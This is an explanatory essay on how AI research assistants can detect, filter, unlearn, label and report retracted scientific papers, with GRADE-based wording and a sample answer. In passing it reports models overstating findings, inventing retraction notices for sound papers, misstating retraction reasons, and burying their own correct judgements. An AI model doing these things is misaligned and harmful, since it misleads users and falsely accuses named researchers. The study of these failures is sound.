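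A journal's rank is weak evidence about a paper, but it is still better than none. A reader who has only two conflicting abstracts and the names of the journals would be right to lean slightly towards the journal with the better record. In medicine, believing a fabricated study can also do more harm than overlooking a sound one. These are good reasons to use rank to break a tie, but not to exclude papers.

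Another reply is that models consider a journal's field as well as its prestige. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave models pairs of papers with equivalent content but different journal names. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health, but 19% for papers on computer vision. This is sensible because a source's credibility depends on the claim. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes this dependence as a core limitation of giving each source a single rating.

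But the same experiments support the objection. Models ranked famous general journals such as *PNAS* highly in almost every field and consistently preferred journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of recent citations. Since the papers in each pair had equivalent content, those preferences came from the journal's name or h5-index alone.

A company can't easily avoid the problem by leaving rank and citations out of the prompt, because the journal's name is enough to trigger a preference. Khan and colleagues found that telling models to disregard their source preferences was largely ineffective. Hiding the name would work better, but it would also hide useful information, such as that the journal is known to be predatory. If the company states how much weight it gives prestige, users can at least see that weight and object to it.

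The most convincing reply is to rely mainly on evidence about the paper itself, such as a retraction, a wrong gene sequence or a failed replication. An AI research assistant can also search for conflicting results. When Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2 to compare the claims in 93 biology papers with other literature, it found an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper, and experts confirmed 70% of them. A contradiction gives the model a reason to look further regardless of where either paper was published, though it doesn't show which one is wrong.

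## Ways to remove, label or check retracted work

The main list of retractions is free and machine-readable, so a retraction is one of the few pieces of evidence about a paper that a program can look up. A developer can use the list before training a model, each time the model answers a question, or both.

### Filtering the training corpus

The simplest approach is to delete retracted papers before training. Retraction Watch publishes a file of retractions, updated on working days, that gives the reason for each one. In January 2025, Crossref added the same entries to its API. Each entry includes a DOI, a date and its source, either the publisher or Retraction Watch.

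A filter would compare every paper in the corpus with the list of retracted papers by DOI. Documents from a web crawl often have no DOI attached, so the developer would have to find it in the text or match titles and years instead. Gracia, working alone with an AI model, used titles and years to find about 12,200 retracted papers in peS2o, so the work should be easy for an AI company. Deleting the papers would remove very little text, since they make up about one in 3,000 documents.

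About 3% of Gracia's matches pointed to another publication of the same work. Whether to delete that version too depends on why the journal retracted the paper. If the journal retracted it for invented data, an earlier version with the same data should also be deleted, but if it retracted the paper as a duplicate, the other version may be the legitimate one.

The filter's biggest weakness is that retractions often come late. In the study by Xu and colleagues, half of the retracted clinical trials were retracted more than 21 months after publication. A filter run when the developer collects the papers would therefore miss most of the trials published in the previous 21 months that journals later retract. Running it again before training the next model helps that model, but not the one already in use.

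A filter for retracted papers also depends on how hard each publisher looks for bad papers. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* found 3.97 retractions per 10,000 publications at Elsevier and 320 at Hindawi, though some of that difference comes from the mass clean-up at Hindawi. Most suspected mill papers have not been retracted, so the filter would leave them in the corpus.

Reviews that repeat a retracted finding would stay too. A corpus such as peS2o has almost no reference lists, so a developer would need a separate citation index to find these reviews. According to Allan's *New: Articles Citing Retracted Research Now Flagged in LibrarySearch*, LibKey, a service that links library users to articles, had already flagged over 500,000 articles that cite retracted research. That is about seven for every retraction on record. Deleting all these articles would remove a lot of sound work, because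 many cite a retracted study only in passing, and some cite it to criticise it.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has filtered retracted papers out of its training corpus. *Dead Science Walking* proposes that journals and conferences require a "training corpus card" with any scientific work produced by AI. The card would list the sources, the date of the newest literature, the share of negative results, and whether the developer removed retracted papers or only flagged them. On the sample card, the entry for retraction filtering is "Yes; Crossref and Retraction Watch", with no date for the check. The card should include that date, because a check done two years ago would have missed every retraction since.

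Nobody seems to have trained the same model with and without retracted papers to see how much filtering improves its answers. Filtering takes little enough effort to be worth doing anyway, but a model not trained on a retracted paper may be less able to recognise it and warn a user about it.

### Unlearning

Developers can't retrain a large model every time a journal retracts a paper. Unlearning is an attempt to stop a trained model from reproducing particular knowledge without retraining it from scratch. In their August 2026 paper *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Snigdha Paul, Manasi Patwardhan and Arman Cohan tested unlearning on scientific claims, using a benchmark they call SciUnlearn.

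The researchers had GPT-5 extract one to five claims from each paper and write eight questions about each claim. The questions were multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank, or about whether a stated reason explains an assertion. The researchers used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to check the questions, then divided them into two sets that cover the same claims in different words. If unlearning with one set removes a claim, the model should also fail the questions about that claim in the other set.

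The benchmark includes 141 claims from 91 papers in Ai2's Dolma corpus. Journals retracted these papers after 2024. Ai2 had already released Dolma by then, so no filter for retracted papers could have removed them.

One of the methods is called gradient difference. Ordinary training makes the right answers more likely by reducing the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Gradient difference does this for knowledge the model should keep and the reverse for knowledge it should lose:

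new parameters = old parameters − η × w₁ × ∇L(keep) + η × w₂ × ∇L(forget)

Here L is the loss, ∇L is the direction of parameter change that raises L fastest, η is the size of each step, and w₁ and w₂ set the balance between keeping and forgetting. The other main method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), penalises the model for giving the unwanted answers as much probability as the original model did. The version in the table also trains the model on knowledge it should keep.

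These are the percentages of exactly correct answers for the retracted papers after unlearning with the first set of questions. The last column gives the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

| Model and method | Trained questions | Reworded questions | Questions on related papers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, before | 87.9 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 58.8 |
| Olmo 3, gradient difference | 44.6 | 78.5 | 86.3 | 58.9 |
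| Olmo 3, NPO | 62.8 | 75.1 | 68.8 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3, before | 84.6 | 76.2 | 83.7 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3, gradient difference | 67.9 | 75.4 | 85.0 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3, NPO | 33.1 | 12.8 | 66.2 | 51.1 |

Gradient difference roughly halved Olmo's score on the trained questions but cut its score on the reworded ones by only 6 points. The loss rose by 3.53 on the trained questions but by only 0.15 on the reworded ones. Users ask questions in their own words, so most of them would still get the retracted claim.

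The team also reversed the test, unlearning with the second set and testing on the first. The effect carried over much better, with Olmo's score on the first set falling from 87.9% to 54.9%. But its score on related papers also fell, from 87.3% to 68.3%, so the method had damaged knowledge it was supposed to keep.

Some of the apparent forgetting may be a change in how the model answers. After gradient difference, Olmo was wrong on 68 of the 101 trained true/false questions about computer-science papers, which is worse than guessing, and on none of the 101 reworded ones. In the team's sample questions, one statement of each true/false pair is true and the other is false. If most of the true statements were in the same set, the model may have learned to answer "false". But true/false questions were only about a fifth of that test, and Olmo also made more errors on the trained questions of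 the other types.

A retraction doesn't make a claim false, so a model that answers "false" has not forgotten the claim in any useful sense. Ideally, it would answer "I don't know" or mention the retraction, but none of these methods trains it to do either.

NPO had a much stronger effect on Llama 3, cutting its score on the reworded questions to 12.8%. Guessing should score between 25% and 50%, depending on the mix of questions, so the model was either avoiding the right answers or no longer answering in the required form. Using NPO to remove 141 claims also lowered the model's MMLU score from 64.8% to 51.1%. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

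Famous retracted papers may be especially hard to make a model unlearn. In the computer-science set, unlearning was more likely to carry over to the reworded questions when a paper had few citations. The team's explanation is that a highly cited paper's claims appear in many other documents, so the model has learned them many times. However, the team used citation counts only as a rough measure of how often the model had seen a claim.

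The models in the study are small, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the retracted-paper test changed all of a model's parameters or only a small added set. The correct answers to 50 open-ended questions about the computer-science papers also became less likely, which is some sign of a broader effect. But for now unlearning isn't a practical way to deal with retractions.

### Labelling

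Labels mark a paper as retracted without removing it. The best evidence on labels comes from law. The European Union corrects errors in its legal acts by publishing a corrigendum, which states what the text should say, while the original stays online. For example, the French version of one directive required employers to keep certain records for "at least one year", and a corrigendum changed this to two years.

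In October 2026, Gracia wrote 59 questions about serious corrections of this kind and put them to five models, from Mistral 7B to Qwen3 235B, without giving them any documents. Of the 295 answers, 167 gave neither the original nor the corrected version. Another 127 gave one of the two, and 57 of those (45%) gave the erroneous original. Only one answer said that the model did not know.

The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 60%. Larger models did not do visibly better. On one question about plastics in contact with food, all five models answered that a safety test was optional, as in the original text, although the correction makes it mandatory.

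A rate of 45% is close to what a model would get by choosing between the versions at random. To find out whether the models could tell the versions apart, Gracia showed them both passages and asked which one was correct and applied. Each pair appeared in both orders, under three conditions:

| What the model saw | Corrected version chosen |
|---|---|
| The two passages alone | 53.4% |
| The passages and the name of the act | 53.4% |
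| The passages, the name, and labels with dates ("original text" or "corrigendum") | 92.9% |

Without labels, the four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. They chose the same version when the order was swapped for only 44 of 236 pairs. With labels, their choice stayed the same for 235 pairs, and they chose the corrected version 99–100% of the time. Mistral 7B chose the corrected version 65% of the time with labels.

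The larger models clearly could use the information once they had it. But this was an easy test, as Gracia acknowledges, because the prompt stated that one passage came from a corrigendum and the label showed which one. Retracted papers are also harder because there is usually no corrected version beside them, so the model has to work out what remains of the claim without the paper. A closer test would be to ask a model about a claim from a retracted paper, with and without a label on the abstract.

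Gracia put the labels in the prompt and did not test labels in training data. Gracia recommends giving each document in a corpus a field that points to any correction or retraction notice, so that developers can decide whether to drop, replace or flag the document.

The closest evidence on labels in training is discouraging. *Believe It or Not* trained models on false documents, some with a line at the top stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The warning weakened the models' belief in the most outrageous claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When asked about the documents directly, the models easily recognised the warning and called the documents false, but they didn't apply this when learning from them. A fabricated cancer study is designed to be plausible, so a similar label might not do much.

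That experiment used many documents about each false fact, added after the main training. Labels might work better if they appeared throughout training, on thousands of different papers. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address before its text, then finished training on text without the addresses. In models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters, this made training more efficient and gave users more control over the output. So models can learn something from a label about a document's source, although a web address is a much better guide to a document's style and subject than to its accuracy.

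*It's All Training* (2026) trained models on text that marked individual claims as confident or uncertain, and the models learned to write similar markers in their own reasoning. In three of the four models, answers with mostly uncertain markers were less accurate. For one, 35% of facts held up when the markers were mostly confident and 25% when they were mostly uncertain. A model might similarly learn to mark claims from retracted papers, but these were small models trained entirely on synthetic text, and none of the markers referred to retractions.

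### Checking when the model answers

A lookup at answer time can pick up a notice that a journal issued after the model's training ended. A research assistant could check each paper it retrieves as follows:

1. Find the paper's DOI in the index or in the text of the PDF. If there isn't one, search by title, authors and year.
2. Look up the DOI in Crossref and the Retraction Watch file, and record the type of notice, its date and the reason.
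3. Search for other versions, such as a preprint or a corrected republication, and check those too.
4. Put the result beside every passage from the paper that the model receives, along with the notice if it is available.
5. Once the model has written its answer, use ordinary code to add a warning to any citation of a retracted paper.

The last step matters because a model may leave out a warning it has received. Tay recommends marking the citation without relying on a language model. The check need not slow the product, because the company can keep its own copy of the Retraction Watch file and update it every working day.

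PDFs that users upload need the same check. Tay recommends extracting the DOI and warning the user if the paper has been retracted, even when the PDF has no retraction mark. Some PDFs have a small "Check for updates" badge that links to the paper's current status, but Tay says most readers never click it.

A preprint has its own DOI, so looking up only that DOI may miss the retraction of the journal version. Searching by title can find the wrong version, so a product that matches by title should tell the user that the match is uncertain.

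Crossref stores the link to a retracted paper in the record of the retraction notice, so a program checking a paper has to search for notices that point to it. The same retraction can also appear twice, once from the publisher and once from Retraction Watch. In the example that Crossref published, the publisher's entry lists the retracted paper, but the Retraction Watch entry lists the notice. This may be a slip in the announcement, but a program that relied on the Retraction Watch entry would mark the notice as retracted.

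Recording the type of notice prevents papers from being wrongly marked as retracted. *Retractions data update* (Portenoy, 2024) reports that OpenAlex once marked about 2,300 works as retracted when journals had only corrected them or published an expression of concern. OpenAlex has since fixed the error. MIT Technology Review reported that Elicit, a research assistant, removes papers that OpenAlex flags, so a similar error could remove sound papers from Elicit without anyone noticing.

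Even a perfect program would miss some retracted papers because the records have gaps. By Sebo and Sebo's count, a check that used only Retraction Watch would miss about one in 14 retracted medical papers. If a check finds no notice, that means only that nobody has recorded one. MSK Library recommends that AI tools use several retraction sources, show the date of their information and let users report mistakes.

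Several products, including Web of Science Research Assistant and Consensus, already do part of this. LibKey Nomad, a browser plug-in, shows retraction warnings in search results. When a reader tries to download a paper that cites retracted work, it also shows a warning page listing the retracted references before the reader continues to the article. Tay mentions another tool, the Feet of Clay detector, which can find papers that cite dozens of retracted works or depend heavily on one.

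These tools could help identify retracted trials in systematic reviews, which a check of the review's own DOI would miss. But readers can't tell from a warning about a reference whether the retracted work affects the review's conclusion. For a meta-analysis, someone would still have to recalculate the result without the retracted trial.

Companies also have to decide whether to hide retracted papers or show them with a warning. Tay suggests leaving them out by default, with an option to include them, clearly marked, for work such as historical research. But when a user names a paper, the product should always report the retraction, because a user who gets no result may assume the search failed and rely on the paper anyway.

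### Scoring the answers

To test whether all this works, a tester could use the score from *Dead Science Walking*, called R_a:

R_a = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / max(1, all papers cited as support)

If an answer cites 20 papers as support and two of them are retracted, with no warning in the answer, its score is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. If the answer warned about one of the two, it would score 0.95. Neutral mentions of a retracted paper, for example in an account of a scandal, don't count toward the score. The "max" only prevents division by zero when an answer cites nothing.

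*Dead Science Walking* estimates that a system citing broadly from PubMed or Semantic Scholar may often score about 0.998 on ordinary questions even if it ignores retractions completely. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a tool that scores 0.998 and one that scores 0.996, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need roughly 12,000 citations from each.

A tool can also raise its score by citing more papers. The same two retracted papers among 40 supporting citations give a score of 0.95 instead of 0.9, even though the answer depends on them just as much. Counting only citations that support a claim prevents the most obvious padding, but someone then has to judge which citations qualify. A retracted paper also lowers the score by the same amount whether it supports the whole answer or a minor detail.

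The score also applies the same penalty to every unmarked retracted paper, whether its data were invented or a journal withdrew it as a duplicate. It applies no penalty for a review whose result depends on retracted trials.

A tester could avoid the padding problem by reporting how often a tool's use of a retracted paper comes with a warning, because citing more sound papers wouldn't change that figure. It was 62% for ChatGPT in the stem-cell test, which took only 93 questions.

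## How a model should state the standing of a scientific claim

A retraction warning describes a paper, but someone who asks a chatbot whether a drug works wants to know about the drug. A model may have to report the paper's status, the reason for it, and how well the evidence now supports the claim. A program can look up the status and often the reason. Assessing the support for the claim takes judgement, and the answer doesn't follow automatically from the other two.

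### When the paper and the claim come apart

In 2023 *Nature* retracted a paper by the physicist Ranga Dias and colleagues that reported superconductivity, the complete loss of electrical resistance, in near-ambient conditions. Gemma 3 explained this retraction wrongly in Thelwall's test. The journal's doubts extended to the resistance data, so a model should say that the claim is now unsupported, rather than that it is false.

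The journal retracted the soy-label study as a duplicate, so the finding keeps whatever support the earlier paper gives it. A reader who had counted two studies should now count only one. The same applies to a paper retracted for plagiarising someone else's results, because the original paper still stands.

A claim can also lose its support without any retraction. Ego depletion is the idea in psychology that using self-control on one task leaves a person with less of it for the next. *Dead Science Walking* describes an older literature in which an AI system would find the original claim, many follow-up experiments, and reviews that treat the effect as real. In 2016 a large replication across many laboratories, with a plan registered in advance, found little support for the effect. An honest study can turn out to be wrong, so this result is not a reason to retract the earlier papers, and a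 product that only checked for retractions would not flag them.

*Dead Science Walking* attributes this kind of failure to search engines optimising for relevance to the query, when the reader needs text that reflects the current state of the claim. For ego depletion, that text is the replication, even if fifty older abstracts match the query better.

### Four ways to handle a retracted paper

Leaving retracted papers out of answers is the simplest policy, and a company can enforce it with ordinary code. A paper with invented data adds nothing useful to the answer to a broad question, and each mention could spread its finding further. Omitting the paper does no harm to readers who have never heard of it, but it gives those who already know the finding no reason to stop believing it.

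Citing a retracted paper with a warning helps a reader who has already seen its finding. Suppose a patient has read in an old article that a drug cuts the risk of a stroke by 20%, and a chatbot now gives the figure as 7%. Without an explanation, the patient can't tell which number to trust. If the answer mentions that a journal retracted the paper on the main trial, the patient can see why the numbers differ and can check the notice. The drawback is that part of the answer is about a retracted paper, and some readers may remember the finding and forget the warning.

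A model could instead judge the claim and mention the paper only if asked. This works well when thirty sound trials agree and one retraction makes no difference. It is also the only one of these policies that helps with ego depletion, where there is no notice to cite. But it depends entirely on the model's judgement, which the reader cannot check, because a model that missed the retraction could write the same sentence as one that had allowed for it.

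A model can avoid much of this risk by deferring to graded reviews, in which experts rate the evidence by a published method. The reviewers have read the full trials, and other people can inspect their reasoning. If a medical question has a recent review, that is probably the best place to start. But many questions have no such review. A review can also rely on retracted trials and go uncorrected, so the model would still have to check the trials it includes.

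These policies can be combined. A sensible default is to answer the question about the claim first, starting from a recent graded review whose trials have no notices against them, if there is one. The answer should mention a retraction if it changes the conclusion, if the user named the paper, or if the user is likely to come across the finding elsewhere. Otherwise, it can leave the retracted paper out.

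### Rating the evidence with GRADE

Most graded reviews in medicine use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, an informal collaboration began the work in 2000, and the method is now considered the standard for developing guidelines. GRADE rates the whole body of evidence on one outcome, such as deaths or hospital visits, rather than a single paper.

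*Effectiveness of Psychological Treatments for Problematic Use of Internet, Video Games*, a review that used the method, sets out the steps. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty and evidence from other studies starts at low. Raters then lower it by one or two levels for serious problems in any of five areas:

- **risk of bias:** faults in how the researchers ran the studies
- **inconsistency:** studies that disagree with each other
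- **indirectness:** patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question
- **imprecision:** a wide range of plausible effects
- **publication bias:** signs that unfavourable studies are missing

Raters can raise the certainty of non-randomised evidence in exceptional cases, such as when the effect is very large. The result is one of four levels, each with standard wording. The table combines the examples in *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* and *Effects of Remote Patient Monitoring on Health Care Utilization*.

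| Certainty | If the treatment seems to help | If it seems to do little |
|---|---|---|
| High | "reduces" the risk | "little to no difference" |
| Moderate | "probably reduces" | "probably little to no difference" |
| Low | "may reduce" | "may make little to no difference" |
| Very low | effect "very uncertain" | effect "very uncertain" |

None of GRADE's five areas directly covers whether the data are genuine. The report of a fabricated trial can describe a flawless design and so do well on risk of bias. Anyone using GRADE, human or model, therefore has to check the trials for retractions and other doubts before rating them.

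Programs can already do parts of the rating. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) compared an automated tool's ratings with human ratings in 115 reviews from the Cochrane Library, a leading collection of systematic reviews. The overall ratings agreed in 63.2% of cases, with a kappa of 0.44 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The tool was right 97% of the time on imprecision, which it judged from the number of participants, but 73% of the time on risk of bias. The paper advises against full automation.

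Language models also struggle to assess risk of bias. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, the models' overall judgements matched Cochrane's in 57.5% of cases for the effect of being assigned to a treatment and 70% for the effect of sticking to it. Some of the mismatch may be ordinary disagreement, because human reviewers often differ too. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* found that ChatGPT-4o agreed with human reviewers more often than some pairs of humans agree with each other, but less often than the best pairs, which agree about 80% of the time.

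Several groups are building systems that keep people involved. *GUIDE* (2026) has two AI agents rate certainty in parallel and calls in an expert when they disagree. This will not catch an error that both agents make. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes GRADErater, an official tool that applies written decision rules under human oversight. A first version exists, but the working group has not yet approved it. HIT Consultant, a trade publication, reports that OpenEvidence has a feature called EvidenceGrade that grades evidence for doctors when they ask a question, including on topics that no guideline covers. That account follows the company's description and isn't a test of accuracy.

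Specialists in Core GRADE, a shorter version of the GRADE method, argue on the EBHC Conference website that AI can speed up the technical steps but can't yet replace the deliberation. For now, a chatbot should quote a published rating where it can, and tell the user when the rating is its own.

### Reworking an answer after a retraction

In an invented example, three trials tested a drug for preventing a second stroke. Each result is the natural logarithm of a ratio, the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it, so 0 means no effect and a negative number means the drug helped. The results were −0.10, −0.05 and −0.60, each with a standard error of 0.10.

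A basic meta-analysis weights each trial by 1 divided by its standard error squared. These trials all have the same standard error, so the pooled effect is their plain average:

(−0.10 − 0.05 − 0.60) / 3 = −0.25

The standard error of the average is 0.10/√3, or about 0.058. Dividing the effect by its standard error gives z, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if z is below −1.96 or above 1.96. Suppose the journal retracts the third trial because nobody can verify its patient records.

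| | All three trials | Without the third |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled effect | −0.25 | −0.075 |
| Standard error | 0.058 | 0.071 |
| z | −4.3 | −1.1 |
| Estimated change in risk | 22% lower | 7% lower |
| 95% confidence interval | 30% lower to 13% lower | 19% lower to 7% higher |

Before the retraction, a model might have written that the drug reduces the risk of a second stroke by about a fifth. That estimate came mostly from the retracted trial, so the model has to replace it, not just add "one of the trials has been retracted" to the end of the sentence.

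It would also be wrong to write that the drug doesn't work, because the two remaining trials are compatible with a worthwhile benefit, no effect or slight harm. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) tested models with a prompt that offered five verdicts: higher, lower, no difference, insufficient data and uncertain effect. "Uncertain effect" fits this case best. Under GRADE, a rater could reasonably lower the certainty of the evidence by two levels for imprecision, which would make it low, and the matching wording would be "may reduce".

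The original answer was too confident even before the retraction. About 89% of the variation between the three results (I²) is beyond what chance would explain, because the third trial found an effect at least six times as large as either of the others. A random-effects analysis, which allows for real differences between trials, gives the same average of −0.25 but a z of only about −1.4. A model's answer based on the separate results as well as the pooled one could have included a warning about the inconsistency, even without evidence that anything was wrong with the third trial.

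The reason for the retraction also matters. If the third trial had duplicated another trial in the analysis, a reviewer would also have to exclude it, because its patients would be counted twice. But if only its introduction were plagiarised and the data were sound, a reviewer could defend keeping it. The fairest answer would then give the result with and without it.

### How models word findings

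Models often make findings sound broader or firmer than they are, even when the source is reliable. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes: dropping a limit on who or what a finding applied to, changing a result from past to present tense, and turning a description into a recommendation.

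One trial found that a weekly dose of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In Llama 3.3's summary, dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for the group, with no mention of the 26 weeks or the comparison with a placebo.

Asking for accuracy usually led to more summaries with a broad conclusion of this kind. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained one. The table shows how many summaries contained one, first with a plain request and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

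| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The odds that a summary of a full medical article contained a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models as for experts writing in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training may reward answers that sound confident and widely useful.

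Some of these changes would not mislead readers. A summary in the present tense can be fair if the evidence is strong, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader claims were true. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, similarly objects that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. Someone who wants the practical meaning of a trial may not want every limit repeated. The dulaglutide example still seems like a real loss, because 26 weeks is a short time to establish that a drug is safe.

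Later systems have a similar problem when they combine many sources. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett tested seven systems that write long research reports in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026). For each main conclusion, one AI agent collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for evidence that contradicted or limited it. An AI judge then scored how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence. On the largest set of questions, 27% of conclusions by GPT Sol 5.6 were materially too strong, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

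An agent told to look for limits will find some for almost any claim, so the differences between systems are more informative than the totals. Singha Roy and colleagues blame the problem partly on systems not reading their sources, and report that GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited. But Luna was one of the two best systems, so unread sources can't explain much of the difference between systems. The method also doesn't check whether the cited documents are reliable, so a report that faithfully repeated a fabricated trial would get a good score.

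A model may also reach the right judgement and then fail to state it. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 presumably new research questions from newly accepted papers and asked models whether anyone had already studied them. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly answered no for 98% of them. In its ordinary answers, it said this plainly for only 8%, and usually described related work as having already done most of the research. Among 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps between their judgements and their answers.

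The study is about novelty, not reliability, but its remedy could also work for retractions. Zyskind had each model make its judgement and check the cited papers separately, then used a fixed template to put the judgement first and describe what the closest paper left unanswered. This raised Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. Across six systems, just telling models to begin with their judgement raised the share from 52% to 63%, compared with 92% for the template, because the rest of the answer made the opening less clear. A research assistant could likewise determine the state of the claim and the status of each paper first, then limit how the model can report them.

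### What readers make of the wording

There doesn't seem to be a published test of how people respond to retraction warnings in chatbot answers. The nearest evidence is about ordinary cautious wording. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people research findings in different wordings and asked how widely each applied and how credible it was. Participants judged that findings in the past tense ("reduced" instead of "reduces") applied less widely, by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, but were no less credible, with credibility scores very slightly higher.

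The participants also chose the wording they thought best for a solid result from one study. 64% of people preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the second version 52% of the time. Many people disliked "might", and one commented that a claim with "might" in it "doesn't need any study at all".

GRADE's standard wording for low certainty, "may reduce", isn't very informative on its own, so a model that uses it should add details such as the size of the effect and the reason for the doubt. When a finding depends on one paper, "this study suggests" has an extra advantage, because a reader who later hears that the paper was retracted will know which claim to reconsider.

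### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions among the ways to reduce the harm from a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). That information plainly includes a retraction that changes the answer.

The rules don't all have the same force. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the levels in the February 2025 version, where "Do not lie" is a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" is only a guideline, the easiest kind of default to override. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 2026 update that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for retractions because people often build a retracted finding into a question, for example by asking what dose of a drug to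 take "since it cuts strokes by a fifth". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the Spec as partly a target, so the Spec isn't evidence of what the models do.

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a "constitution" of principles (*SpecEval*, 2025). In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even where that conflicts with official scientific bodies, and to volunteer information that a user would want. Matching confidence to the evidence would count against repeating a review's conclusion after one of its main trials has been retracted, and the principle of volunteering information supports mentioning the retraction without being asked.

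### Too many warnings and false accusations

Warnings about recorded retractions are unlikely to overwhelm readers. Anton Sokolov estimates that there are about two retractions per 1,000 papers, so an answer that cites ten papers at random has a 2% chance of including a retracted one (1 − 0.998¹⁰). Warnings based on suspicion would be far more common. The classifier built by Scancar and colleagues flagged 9.87% of cancer papers, so an answer that cites ten of them at random would have a 65% chance of including at least one flagged paper. Readers would soon learn to skip a warning that appeared on most answers about cancer.

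Unnecessary caution can also change what people do. Zyskind showed models' answers to other AI models standing in for researchers deciding whether to pursue a project. When an answer didn't say the question was open, the AI readers advised explaining what the project would add to earlier work in 84% of cases, compared with 23% when the answer plainly said it was open. They still usually recognised that nobody had studied the question. Human readers may react differently, and the results were mixed when AI readers saw the corrected answers.

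A false accusation does a different kind of harm because it affects a named researcher who isn't part of the conversation and may never find out. Models have invented retraction notices for sound papers. They can also make a real retraction sound worse than the notice does, as Gemma 3 did when it attributed the Dias retraction to fabricated data.

A model should call a paper retracted only when it has found a record of the retraction. It should take the reason from the retraction notice, and tell the reader if the notice gives none. It should never state that a paper came from a mill just because a program flagged it.

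Staying silent about suspicions can also mislead readers, since most suspected mill papers will never be retracted. But a model can lower its confidence in a claim without accusing anyone. If a treatment's only support is one small study that nobody has repeated, the model can state that. This gives readers the caution they need without being unfair to an honest author.

### A sample answer

Suppose someone asks whether the stroke drug in the pooled example works, after the retraction of the third trial. A good answer might read:

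> The drug may slightly reduce the risk of a second stroke, but the evidence is too limited to be sure. In the two trials that have not been retracted, the risk was about 7% lower with the drug, and the true effect could plausibly range from a 19% reduction to a 7% increase. Older reviews give a reduction of about 22%, but that figure depended heavily on a third trial, which its journal retracted in March 2026 because the patient records could not be verified. A search of Crossref and the Retraction Watch Database on 5 December 2026 found no notices for the other two trials. The low-certainty rating is this assistant's own, not one from a published review.

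The answer begins with the drug because the question was about the drug. "May slightly reduce" is GRADE's wording for a small effect at low certainty. The numbers come right after it because readers learn very little from "may" alone. The range also keeps readers from concluding that the drug has no effect.

The answer includes the older figure of 22% because the user may already have seen it, or may see it later in an uncorrected review. It explains the difference by naming the retraction, its date and the journal's reason. It doesn't use the word "fraud", because records can be impossible to verify for other reasons. It would also link to the notice and all three trials.

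The answer includes the search date because a journal could retract another trial the following week, and it uses "found no notices" to avoid calling the two trials reliable. The last sentence makes clear that no panel of experts has checked the rating.

The order of the answer should depend on the question. If the user had asked about the third trial by name, the answer should open with its retraction and the reason for it, then report what the other two trials found.
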